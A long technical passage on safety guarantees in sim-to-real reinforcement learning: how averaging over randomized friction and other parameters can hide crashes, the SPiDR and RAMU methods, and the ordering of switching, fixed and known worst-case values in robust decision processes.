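The average depends on the distribution of frictions, which the engineer chooses. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) noted in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* that earlier work had set such distributions by hand, and showed that the choice strongly affects how well a policy performs in the real world. In the table, the car stays at 20 m/s and 50 m, and only the distribution changes.

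| Frictions in training | Average margin | Share that crash | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.3 to 0.9 | +12.7 m | 18% | −18.0 m |
| Uniform, 0.3 to 1.2 | +18.6 m | 12% | −18.0 m |
| 0.3 to 0.9, with 90% of draws above 0.6 | +20.5 m | 3.6% | −18.0 m |
| Uniform, 0.5 to 0.9 | +20.0 m | 0% | +9.2 m |
| Uniform, 0.1 to 0.9 | −6.0 m | 38% | −153.9 m |

Raising the upper end of the range from 0.9 to 1.2 raises the average by almost 6 m, although the car does no better on any slippery road. The new draws all come from surfaces where it stops easily, so dangerous surfaces make up a smaller share of the total. Extending the range down to 0.1 makes the average negative. Unlike the average, the worst-case value can only fall or stay the same when the range is extended.

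Randomizing more quantities can further reduce the weight of crashes in the average. Suppose the car has a larger initial gap and crashes only if the friction is in the lowest 18% of its range and the brake delay is in the highest 10%. If the two are independent, only 1.8% of the episodes contain a crash. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* that average-case training is unacceptable in many safety-critical applications, because the agent must also do well in environments with little weight in the average.

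Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how the width of the randomization range affects policies in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, both without randomization and with mass, damping, actuator strength, friction and link length scaled over four increasingly wide ranges. One set of tests used dynamics far from the normal values. The two widest training ranges, Broad and Extensive, covered these test conditions, but they didn't consistently give better results than narrower ranges that left out some or all of them.

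Hamed and colleagues attribute this partly to experience being spread more thinly over a wide range. Based on their published ranges, and assuming the five quantities vary independently, about 3.1% of the Broad training draws fall in the region the shifted tests come from, compared with 0.19% of the Extensive draws. The study measured total reward in simulation, not safety, so it supports the point about dilution only indirectly.

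Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. It also describes automatic domain randomization, which widens each range once the policy performs well enough in the current one. A safety critic trained alongside such a policy would average over a distribution that changed during training, so its value for the same gap and speed could change even though the real road stayed the same.

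Even a worst-case critic can miss failures if the training range is too narrow. With frictions from 0.5 to 0.9, no training episode from 50 m ends in a crash, so the critic would give a positive value. On a real road with μ = 0.35, the car would overshoot by 8 m. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the same problem in legged robots, which slip and fall if the friction values used in training are higher than the ground's real friction.

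### States that are safer than their average

A filter that uses the averaged value can also reject a safe state. If the car is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the fixed-friction average is −7.3 m, but on a road with μ = 0.8 the car would stop after 25.5 m. It would stop in time at any friction above 0.68, which is 37% of the range. A filter that uses this average brakes 14.7 m earlier than necessary on the best surface and 30.6 m too late on the worst. A worst-case filter starts braking at 68.0 m on every surface, so it brakes too early more often.

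Even when most parameters are safe, a few severe failures can make the average negative. In the last row of the table above, the car stops in time at 62% of the frictions from 0.1 to 0.9. The average is −6.0 m only because the car overshoots so far on the most slippery surfaces.

Averaging doesn't change the decision of a filter with a threshold at zero if the value has the same sign under every parameter. At 20 m/s, the car can stop in time at every friction from 0.3 to 0.9 if the gap is more than 68.0 m, and at none of them if it is less than 22.7 m. In both cases, the average has the same sign as the value under the true friction. The signs must match under a single policy, which they don't in the earlier example where dry and icy roads require steering in opposite directions. Even then, the result holds only for the average over fixed parameters, because the redrawn value can be negative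 even when every fixed parameter is safe.

Even when all the simulators agree, a policy trained on them can be unsafe if the real system differs from them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions and a costly state that also earns the reward. For one choice of numbers, the first action leads to that state with probability 60% in every simulator, and the second with probability 50%. In the real system, the probabilities are 70% and 60%. If the safety limit is 60%, training selects the first action because it earns more, and the policy then breaks the limit in the real system. The paper uses this example to show how domain randomization fails, and also warns that averaging over dynamics can underestimate the true cost. In this example, though, all the simulators have the same probabilities, so the whole error comes from their mismatch with the real system.

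### A formal guarantee for an average over environments

Some guarantees are deliberately about an average. Hsu, Ren and colleagues prove one in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023) for robots that use a camera to navigate unfamiliar rooms. They train a task policy and a backup policy in simulated rooms with random furniture, using the discounted safety Bellman equation for the backup. In a second stage, called Lab, they adjust the task policy in rooms from the same distribution as the rooms where the robot will work. The Lab rooms are also simulated, but have realistic layouts.

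The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It applies to a distribution P over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. Let P₀ be the distribution before the Lab stage and N the number of Lab rooms. With probability at least 1−δ over the choice of those rooms,

expected score in new rooms ≥ average score in the Lab rooms − √C

C = (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)

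KL(P‖P₀) measures how far the Lab stage has moved the distribution of policies. The safety score is 1 if the robot never enters the failure set during the episode and 0 if it enters it even once. Each room's score therefore depends on the worst moment in that room, but the guarantee applies only to the average score across rooms.

The deduction √C shrinks as the number of rooms, N, grows. With the δ = 0.01 used in the experiments and no change to the policies, it is 0.20 for 100 rooms and 0.07 for 1,000. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of the formula. Their guaranteed safety rate in rooms with densely packed furniture rose from 0.41 with 100 Lab rooms to 0.63 with 1,000.

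For the realistic layouts, 1,000 Lab rooms gave a guaranteed safety rate of 0.708. The rate in new simulated rooms was 0.794. A four-legged robot then avoided collisions in 26 of 30 trials at ten real locations, a rate of 0.867. Both rates are consistent with the guarantee, although 30 trials are too few to determine the real rate precisely. The guarantee still allows a collision in up to 29% of runs, and it doesn't identify the rooms where collisions happen. The robot could collide every time in one kind of room if that kind were rare enough.

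The proof assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. If a company puts robots in thousands of homes that match this distribution, the average describes how often its robots will collide. But a household with one robot has a single layout and floor, and the average does not separately limit the risk there. The robot can at least see the layout through its camera, while a parameter-blind critic for a braking car has no comparable information about the friction before the car starts to brake.

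## What experiments found, and what a pessimism penalty adds

In tests on two real robots and six simulated tasks, policies trained with plain domain randomization exceeded their safety limits, while those trained with SPiDR, which adds a penalty wherever the simulators predict different next states, stayed within them. However, the limits in these studies apply to the expected sum of costs over an episode, whereas a safety critic estimates the lowest margin.

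### Limits on total cost

A cost c(s, a) is a number that training charges at each step. It is zero or positive, and higher is worse, so it runs in the opposite direction to a safety margin. Under parameter θ, a policy π has the expected total cost

C_θ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

Training looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose total cost stays within a budget d. With domain randomization, both the reward and the cost become averages over θ:

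maximize E_θ[J_θ(π)] subject to E_θ[C_θ(π)] ≤ d

A limit on summed cost can allow failures that a limit on the minimum safety margin would not. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and the budget for the total is 100. A walking robot can exceed its joint limits on one step in ten and still count as safe, although its lowest margin is negative. The results below don't measure crash rates or show whether a safety filter would have intervened in time. The expected sum equals the probability of failure only if a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, every other step has a cost of 0, and discounting is negligible.

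The averaging does carry over to costs. Parameters with low costs offset those with high costs, just as large margins on dry asphalt offset crashes on ice. In the main version of SPiDR, As and colleagues also train a cost critic Q_c(s, a) on one-step targets. This critic is parameter-blind because it doesn't receive θ, so it learns the same kind of mixed value.

### Where randomized policies exceeded their budgets

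The first robot was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a target among three obstacles without leaving a rectangular arena. Each collision counted against a safety budget in proportion to a power of the car's speed, so hard impacts counted more than light ones. The policies trained with domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but went far over it in five real-world trials. They also did worse at the task because the car often overshot the target.

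The second robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk forwards, move sideways and turn. Each step added 1 to the safety cost if any joint angle went beyond 75% of its limit, because the legs can hit each other before the joints reach their stops. In ten real trials, the randomized policies again exceeded a cost budget they had met in simulation. The result was the same with a different learning algorithm.

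Plain domain randomization exceeded the budget in the test version of all six simulated tasks: the race car, a small robot crossing a field of hazards, a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker, a four-legged runner and a humanoid. In five tasks, the tests varied quantities that training had held fixed. For example, training for the four-legged runner varied the strength of some actuators, and the tests also changed the density of the body and the friction of the ground. For the race car, training used a simplified model without tyre forces, and the test used a model that included them. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't bring the simulated car within its budget.

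As and colleagues call this constraint underestimation and measure it as the real or test cost minus the average cost in training. The difference can have two causes. The real parameters may be among the simulated ones but produce a higher cost than the average, or the real system may behave unlike any of the simulators. These experiments can't separate the two causes, because every simulated test included dynamics from outside the training set and nobody knows the true parameters of the real robots.

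In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) report a separate comparison with mixed results for randomization. They trained in 2,048 environments and tested in 64 new ones, at several distances from the training conditions. On the hazard-field task, with a budget of 10, the randomized policy's average cost was 9.6 in training and 35.9 in the tests. A policy trained without randomization had a lower test cost of 29.6. On a simulated driving task with a budget of 20, randomization reduced the test cost from 31.0 to 21.6, still over budget.

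### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from a bound on the real cost. Let D_θ(s, a) be the distance between the next states that simulator θ and the real system produce from the same state and action. If the next state is random, D is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Then

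C_real(π) ≤ E_θ[C_θ(π)] + γL E_θ[ Σ_t γ^t D_θ(s_t, a_t) ]

where L is the largest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state. The proof replaces simulated steps with real ones, one at a time. Each replacement moves the next state by D on average, so it changes the future cost by at most L·D. As and colleagues write the last term as an average over visited states instead of a sum, which changes the factor γL to γL/(1−γ).

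To be cautious, they use the largest distance over all the simulators and add it to the cost of each step:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL max_θ D_θ(s, a)

The paper's main theorem shows that a policy whose average penalized cost stays within d also keeps its real cost within d. It assumes that L and the largest distance are finite and that at least one policy can meet the penalized limit. The assumption about L is demanding near an obstacle. If a few centimetres separate a near miss from a high-cost crash, L may be very large, and if the cost jumps at the point of contact, there may be no finite L.

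Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates the penalty from disagreement among simulators. It sends the same state and action through n simulators with independently drawn parameters and adds up the variances of the resulting next states:

v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s′_{1,j}, …, s′_{n,j})

Here s′_{i,j} is the j-th coordinate of the next state in simulator i. The cost used in training is c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where the engineer chooses the weight λ.

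The rest of training stays almost the same. The policy still runs in many randomized simulators in parallel. At each step, the algorithm also simulates the chosen action in the n additional simulators, computes v from their next states and discards those states. It stores the ordinary transition with the penalized cost, and any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the result. The penalty can use information that the policy doesn't receive. In one test, the policy received only camera images of the pole and cart, while the simulator calculated v from the true state. The policy stayed within its budget.

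A second theorem connects the variance to the distance. With high probability,

max_θ D_θ(s, a) ≤ C₁ v(s, a) + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where ε limits how far the real system and each simulator may differ from the mixture of all the simulators, measured by KL divergence. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not C₂ε, so λ must be large enough to cover that term too. The theorem also assumes a bounded state space and a minimum spread among the next states.

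The condition on ε is strict because KL divergence is infinite if one system can produce a next state to which the mixture assigns probability zero. In the braking example, each friction value gives exactly one next speed, and a continuous range of frictions gives any single speed a probability of zero. The condition therefore fails even if the true friction is inside the range. Random noise in the dynamics can remove this problem, but ε is still large if the real system is far from the simulated ones. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, add that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure under an assumed uncertainty set, not to the individual policy in the environment where it runs.

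### The three-state counterexample

The two-action example from the previous section shows the difference between the two penalties. Each action leads from state 0 to either state 1 or state 2, where the agent then stays. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 gives neither. The first action reaches state 1 with probability 60% in every simulator and 70% in reality. For the second action, these probabilities are 50% and 60%. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost of reaching state 1 is 9, and the budget is 5.4.

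| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost | Variance v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.24 |
| Second | 4.5 | 5.4 | 0.25 |

Domain randomization selects the first action, although the only safe policy is to always choose the second. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the same failure can occur with any mismatch of up to 25 percentage points, however small.

They write that the failure is "not only due to the averaging cost constraint" but also to mismatch. But all the simulators here are identical, so averaging does not contribute to the failure, and training against the worst simulator would select the same action.

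The exact penalty solves the problem. The distance D is 0.1 for both actions and L is 10, so the penalty adds 0.9 to each action's cost. The penalized costs, 6.3 and 5.4, equal the real costs, and only the second action fits the budget.

The variance comes entirely from the randomness inside each simulator, so it doesn't measure the mismatch, and it is slightly higher for the safer action. With many samples, λ = 3.6 happens to raise the cost of the second action to exactly 5.4, but an engineer could not identify that λ from the simulators. With λ = 1.8, the best policy under the penalized limit would still choose the first action about half the time and have a real cost of 5.9. With any λ above 3.6, no policy would meet the limit.

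### Results with the penalty

In experiments by As and colleagues, SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots and in all six simulated tasks. The Go1 followed its commands about as well as with plain domain randomization, and the car did better than before because driving more slowly kept it from overshooting.

The researchers varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128 in three of the simulated tasks. With eight or more simulators, the policies met the budget in all three tasks, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly. With n = 1, there is no disagreement to measure, so the method reduces to plain domain randomization.

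Simply training the car with a smaller budget, either 7.5 or 0, reduced the real cost, but not enough. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the limit. A smaller budget has the same effect as a uniform penalty, whereas SPiDR's penalty depends on the state and action. For the pole on a cart, v generally rose with the force applied. For any nonzero force, it was highest near the upright position, where small differences in the dynamics have large effects.

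The weight λ needs tuning for each system. On the real car, the policies with the penalty used weights from 45 to 65. In a simulated pole-balancing task, λ = 0.6 met the budget for every size of mismatch tested, with some loss of reward. The weights for the two systems aren't comparable, because v adds squared quantities in different units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres, for example, would multiply the position term in v by 10,000.

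As and colleagues recommend first recording the typical size of v in simulation, then choosing a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. Engineers then try the largest λ on the real robot and lower it until the real cost approaches the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which depends on how well the engineers judge their simulator. Later runs use real data to recover performance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also uses SPiDR to train cautious starting policies for an algorithm that keeps learning in the target environment.

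Han and Feng's results for SPiDR were less favourable. On the hazard-field task, SPiDR reduced the test cost from 35.9 to 11.2, still slightly above the budget of 10, and the reward fell from 83 to 43. On the driving task, the cost fell from 21.6 to 18.5, within the budget of 20, and the reward fell from 405 to 280. They found that SPiDR sometimes avoided costs by stopping the agent completely.

A benchmark in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. In each of the 14 test conditions, one quantity such as friction or mass lay outside its training range. SPiDR kept 84% of episodes within the budget for joint-limit costs, and plain domain randomization kept none, although both opened the drawer equally often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the randomized policy trained for reward alone, with no limit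 on cost.

### Giving bad transitions more weight

An earlier method, RAMU, changes the critic's target instead of the cost. Queeney and Benosman introduced it in 2023, and the name stands for "risk-averse model uncertainty". For each recorded transition, RAMU creates n altered next states, which represent different possible dynamics. It computes a cost target for each, sorts the targets from worst to best, and takes a weighted mean with the weights

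w_i = g(i/n) − g((i−1)/n), where g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the five samples used in the experiments, the worst target gets 46% of the weight and the others get 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. An ordinary mean would give each 20%, and a worst-case target would give the worst one 100%. With many samples, a worst outcome that has a probability of 1% would get a weight of 5.7%.

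Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to finding the worst average over a set of reweighted distributions. The reweighting happens separately at every state and action, so the method doesn't represent a friction value that stays fixed during an episode. In their experiments, RAMU multiplies the change in each state coordinate by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of varying physical parameters, so it needs data from only one training environment.

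The experiments compared RAMU with two forms of domain randomization on five simulated tasks. Depending on the task, the tests varied the length of the pole or the length or density of the robot's torso. One form of randomization varied the same quantity during training, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different quantity, such as ground friction when the tests changed torso density. The table shows how often the policies met the budget and how their average cost compared with that of a policy trained in a single environment with no robustness measures.

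| Training method | Within budget | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, no robustness measure | 51% | 1.00 |
| Randomizing a different quantity | 55% | 1.02 |
| RAMU with an ordinary mean | 74% | 0.67 |
| Randomizing the same quantity | 76% | 0.72 |
| RAMU with extra weight on bad targets | 80% | 0.51 |
| Training with an adversary | 82% | 0.48 |

The adversary in the last row took over the controls on 5% of training steps and tried to increase the cost. Which quantity was randomized made a difference of 21 percentage points, much more than the 6 points RAMU gained from weighting bad targets more heavily. Even when training randomized the right quantity, about a quarter of the results were over budget. Averaging isn't the only possible reason, because half of the test range lay outside the training range.

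In As and colleagues' later tests, RAMU and SPiDR performed similarly on the four standard control tasks, but RAMU exceeded the budget on the simulated race car. The real Go1 robot followed the commands in only 12% of trials with RAMU and fell in the rest, while it completed every trial with SPiDR. As and colleagues think the main reason is that RAMU was trained in a single simulator, and they suggest combining it with domain randomization. The Go1 result is therefore weak evidence about whether a penalty works better than a risk-averse weighting.

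### How far the penalty moves the average

SPiDR's proof deals with summed costs, but the same argument works for a safety critic that evaluates a fixed policy when the real dynamics are deterministic. Let L now be the largest rate at which the policy's real safety value changes with the state, and subtract the penalty from every training target:

y = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), V(s′) } − γL max_θ D_θ(s, a)

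Replacing the real next state with a simulated one changes the real value by at most L·D, and taking the minimum can't enlarge that change. So if V doesn't overestimate the real value at the next state, the penalized target doesn't overestimate it at the current state, and neither does a weighted mean of such targets. A parameter-blind critic with this exact penalty would therefore never overestimate the policy's discounted safety value, even though it still averages over θ. If the penalty covered the distance to every plausible system, the critic wouldn't overestimate the value for any of them, including the worst.

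Replacing the exact penalty with λv loses this guarantee unless λ is large enough. The variance is itself an average, so it also gives little weight to rare parameters. Suppose a share w of the parameters moves the next state by a distance Δ and all the others agree. The variance is then w(1−w)Δ², which is 0.25Δ² if w is one half and 0.0099Δ² if w is 1%. If w is 1% and n = 8, there is a 92% chance that none of the additional simulators has one of the rare parameters. A larger λ increases the penalty for rare and common disagreements by the same factor, so a λ large enough for the rare ones can make the policy far too cautious elsewhere.

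The variance also measures disagreement about the next state, not about whether the system will fail. When the car from the previous section brakes fully with μ between 0.3 and 0.9, its speed after 0.1 s has a variance of about 0.029 m²/s² across the simulators. The penalty is the same whether the obstacle is 50 m or 500 m away. If the car brakes only as hard as the most slippery surface allows, every simulator gives the same next speed and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore favours early, gentle braking, which stops the car in time on every surface if it starts at least 68 m before the obstacle. But coasting towards the obstacle also has zero penalty, so only the cost of a crash pushes the policy to brake in time.

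## What "safe for every plausible parameter" can mean

"Safe for every plausible parameter" can describe three different requirements, and a state that meets one can fail another. The requirements differ in whether the parameter can change during a run and whether the controller has access to its value.

### Three worst-case values and their order

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic once θ is known. A policy may now base each action on all the states and actions so far, but the same history must always lead to the same action. The lowest margin of a run then depends only on the starting state, the policy and the parameter at each step.

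The switching value lets the parameter take a new value in Θ at every step:

V_switch(s) = max over policies of min over θ₀, θ₁, … of min over t of l(s_t)

It helps to picture an adversary, an imaginary opponent who sees each action and then picks the most harmful parameter for that step.

The fixed value keeps one θ for the whole run, but the policy doesn't receive it:

V_fixed(s) = max over policies of min over θ of min over t of l(s_t)

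This is the worst-case value of the earlier examples. A single policy has to work for every θ in Θ, although it may learn about θ from how the system moves.

The known value gives θ to the policy before the run begins:

V_known(s) = min over θ of max over policies of min over t of l(s_t)

The maximum over policies is the ordinary reachability value V_θ(s) for one simulator, so V_known(s) is the smallest V_θ(s) in the set.

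The three values always have the same order:

V_switch(s) ≤ V_fixed(s) ≤ V_known(s)

The first inequality holds because the adversary's sequences include the constant ones, so for any policy, the minimum over all sequences is at most the minimum over constant θ. Maximizing both sides over policies preserves the inequality. For the second, any policy's worst result over Θ is at most its result under any particular θ, which is at most V_θ(s). Since this is true for every θ, the policy's worst result is at most V_known(s), and so is the highest worst-case result over all policies.

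The sets of states with a value of at least zero are nested in the same order. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of the safe set as the main measure of how conservative a safety filter is. By that measure, a filter based on the switching value is the most conservative of the three.

For the car that brakes from 20 m/s at a gap of 50 m, all three values are −18.0 m. Full braking is best on every surface, and the lowest friction is the most harmful throughout the stop, so the adversary gains nothing by switching. The values can differ when the worst parameter changes from moment to moment. For example, a tall van needs grip to brake but may tip over in a sharp turn if there is too much grip. An adversary who can switch would choose ice while the van brakes and dry asphalt while it turns.

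### A fork with ice on one side

A robot at a fork must go left or right. One side is icy and the other is dry, but the robot can't see which is which. The margin is +1 at the fork and on the dry side, and −1 on the ice. The parameter θ is the icy side, and the ice is on the right in 90% of training episodes. The discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore.

A robot that knows θ takes the dry side, so V_known is +1. A robot that doesn't know θ could hit ice whichever way it goes. No policy can guarantee more than −1, so V_fixed and V_switch are both −1. The average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for going left and −0.8 for going right, so the critic values the fork at 0.8. A last-resort filter wouldn't intervene, and a robot that followed the critic would go left and end up on ice in one episode out of ten.

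Now suppose the robot can press one foot onto the right-hand path before it chooses. The foot slides if the path is icy and holds if it is dry, and the margin stays at +1 either way. The robot then pulls the foot back and stands at the fork as before. A policy with memory goes left if the foot slid and right if it held, which guarantees +1 for either θ and raises V_fixed from −1 to +1. A policy that uses only the current state still guarantees only −1, because that state is the same whether the foot slid or held.

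The probe doesn't help if the parameter can switch. The adversary can let the foot slide on the right, wait for the robot to go left, and then move the ice to the left, so V_switch stays at −1.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a similar example with rewards, in which the system returns to the fork forever. One action leads to a place worth a reward of 1 and the other to a place worth nothing, but which action is which is unknown at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best guaranteed return is 2.37 if the two actions can swap their effects at every visit. It is 4.29 if they can't, because the first visit reveals which action is which, and it would be 4.74 if this were known from the start.

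These returns are expected values, so a policy without access to the answer can choose by coin toss and earn half the reward on average. In the safety version, a coin toss still puts the robot on ice half the time, so the margin it guarantees is −1, the same as always going left.

### Where the averaged value falls

The switching value obeys a recursion of its own. After the adversary has picked a parameter for the current step, all of Θ is available again for the next one. The problem at the next state therefore has the same form as the problem at the current state:

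V_switch(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over θ of V_switch(f_θ(s, a)) }

Rao and colleagues use a discounted equation of this kind, in which the disturbance can depend on the controller's past and present actions but not on future ones.

To compare this with a parameter-blind critic, write the discounted version with the action as an input:

Q_switch(s, a) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min over θ of min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q_switch(f_θ(s, a), a′) }

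The mixed system describes a critic trained on one-step targets. Its equation differs from the switching system's only in using the weighted mean Σ_θ w(θ|s,a) instead of the minimum over θ, so the averaged value is never below the switching value.

If both recursions start from the same guess, the mixed and switching estimates are equal at first. Whenever the mixed estimate is at least as high as the switching estimate at every state and action, each parameter's target is also at least as high in the mixed recursion. A weighted mean is never below its smallest term, so the order still holds after the next update. Both updates are contractions, so each recursion converges to its only solution, and the mixed solution is at least as high as the switching solution at every state and action.

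The proof assumes only that the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and apply to parameters in Θ. The exact averaged value is therefore never below the switching value, whatever the training distribution. Discounting can only raise the switching value, so the averaged value is never below the undiscounted switching value either. An adversary who can switch parameters can force a failure if the averaged value is negative, and may still be able to if it is positive.

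The plank example showed that no such rule exists for the fixed value. The table adds the fork, and its last row uses the plank variant in which a slip makes the robot fall on some planks but not on others. The averaged values there come from single training steps that start from every state.

| Example | Switching | Fixed | Known | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Fork after a probe | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.8 |
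| Planks, fall after a mixture of slips and firm steps | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |

At the plain fork, the average is too high because ice on the left has a weight of only 10%. After the probe, the average is too low because the critic receives only the current state, so it can't use the probe's result. This assumes that the policy collecting the data also ignores the probe. On the planks, the average is too low because the mixed system combines wet and dry planks in one crossing.

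By contrast, if θ stays fixed throughout each episode, a policy's average result is never below its worst result over Θ. The average can still be good when the policy fails for some θ, but it doesn't count failures that could happen only if θ changed during an episode.

### Rectangularity

The recursion for the switching value works because the adversary's choice at one step doesn't restrict its later choices. This is the rectangularity assumption, which *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes as a form of independence.

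The name "rectangular" describes the shape of the set of possible parameters. Suppose a car passes through two states, with friction μ₁ at the first and μ₂ at the second, each between 0.3 and 0.9. The possible pairs fill a square if the two values are independent, but only its diagonal, μ₁ = μ₂, if the road has a single unknown friction. A recursion that takes the minimum over friction separately at each state considers the whole square, including pairs such as (0.3, 0.9) that a uniform road can't produce.

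The assumption has two forms. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the transition probabilities at each state are independent of those at other states. It is sa-rectangular if they are also independent across actions. An adversary who responds to the action, as in the equation for V_switch, corresponds to the sa-rectangular form.

Grand-Clément proves a converse for expected sums of rewards. If the recursion gives the correct worst case for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, then the uncertainty set must be rectangular, at least after adding all mixtures of its members. For any other set, the recursion still converges, but it gives the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. An engineer who intends one fixed friction but takes the minimum over θ inside the recursion will therefore compute the switching value.

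The theorem allows exceptions for particular problems, such as the braking car, where the lowest friction is worst for the car at every state. The diagonal therefore contains the adversary's best pair, and the rest of the square gives the adversary no advantage.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguish stationary uncertainty, which stays the same throughout a run, from time-varying uncertainty. They consider the stationary version more natural for building uncertainty sets from data, but because it seemed hard to solve, they solve the time-varying version as a conservative bound. For discounted costs, they report that the gap between the two vanishes as the horizon grows.

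This result doesn't extend to a friction value shared by all states. Their recursion optimizes the transition probabilities at each state separately, so it assumes independence between states. Iyengar objected that their earlier report did not recognize the role of rectangularity. Without rectangularity, the recursion may not give the worst-case value.

The fixed value also has a recursion, but it needs more than the state. It has to keep track of the set C of parameters that the run so far hasn't ruled out:

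W(s, C) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over s′ of W(s′, C′) }

Here s′ ranges over the next states that some parameter in C can produce, and C′ contains the parameters in C that produce that s′. The fixed value at the start is W(s, Θ). At the fork, C contains both possibilities before the probe and only one afterwards, so the same position has a value of −1 before the probe and +1 after it.

With 20 possible friction values, C can be any of 1,048,575 non-empty sets. The known value takes only 20 ordinary recursions, one for each friction value, and the switching value takes a single recursion that compares 20 next states for every action. When transitions are random, finding the policy with the best guaranteed return across even two given systems is NP-hard in general, according to Grand-Clément, so no efficient algorithm is known for all cases. Checking a given policy on a uniform road is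 much easier, because an engineer can simulate it at each friction value.

### What independence costs

A filter based on the switching value V_switch can reject behaviour that is safe on every real surface. In the last plank example, it would stop the robot from crossing because an adversary could alternate between wet and dry planks. A simulator with shorter time steps gives the adversary more chances to switch, even if the road stays the same.

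*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes policies from the robust recursion as very conservative, especially when the uncertainty set is large. It argues that many applications need robustness to dynamics that stay constant during a run. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the original motivation for non-rectangular models to this conservatism. Some of these models link the uncertainty at different states or time steps, which produces less cautious policies but gives up the general recursion.

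The switching value is cautious, but it lets a controller do without memory. Iyengar proves that under rectangularity the best policy for summed rewards needs only the current state and, for a fixed horizon, the time. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) use an adversary that shifts the model parameters differently at each state. They point out that the usual methods for estimating hidden quantities can't infer such a shift. At the fork, the robot can remember the result of its probe, but that result is useless if the ice can move.

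If the policy has no memory and the set is rectangular, a fixed adversary can do as much harm as a switching one. The adversary then faces an ordinary decision problem, which it can solve optimally by making the same choice every time the system visits the same state and action. Zouitine and colleagues use this equivalence to work with fixed dynamics. When all states share a single friction value, the equivalence can fail even without memory, as in the plank example, because the adversary may need different frictions at different states.

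### Fixed friction, slow drift and gusts

V_fixed matches the requirement for a uniform road with unknown friction. The switching value is a safe lower bound, and it becomes more realistic on a road with scattered patches of ice, where the friction changes as the car moves. V_known is suitable only if the controller can identify θ before making a choice that depends on θ. The minimum of a parameter-conditioned critic over a range of frictions is V_known, which is +1 at the fork even for a robot that doesn't know where the ice is.

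Achieving V_fixed may require a policy with memory. Only history-dependent policies form a complete class under domain randomization, a point that As et al. acknowledge, although they train memoryless policies for simplicity. An evaluation of a memoryless controller should therefore not assume that the controller can use information from an earlier probe.

A quantity that drifts slowly, such as the temperature of the brakes, falls between the fixed and switching cases. The engineer can restrict the adversary to sequences in which the parameter changes by at most δ per step:

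|θ_{t+1} − θ_t| ≤ δ

With δ = 0, this gives V_fixed. When δ is as large as the whole range of θ, it gives V_switch. Any other δ gives a value between those two, because a larger δ adds sequences without removing any. If the ice at the fork needs at least ten minutes to form or melt, the robot can still secure +1 with a five-minute-old probe if it makes its choice and leaves the fork within the next five minutes. For a braking manoeuvre of a few seconds, treating the brake temperature as fixed may be accurate enough.

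Gusts can change from step to step, so the switching value is appropriate if the filter must withstand every sequence of gusts within a stated limit. It is calculated as if every gust pushed in the most harmful direction, whereas independent gusts partly cancel. If an occasional failure is acceptable, the probability of failure is more informative.

A real car may face unknown friction and gusts in the same run. The matching requirement then combines a fixed θ with a disturbance d that can change at every step:

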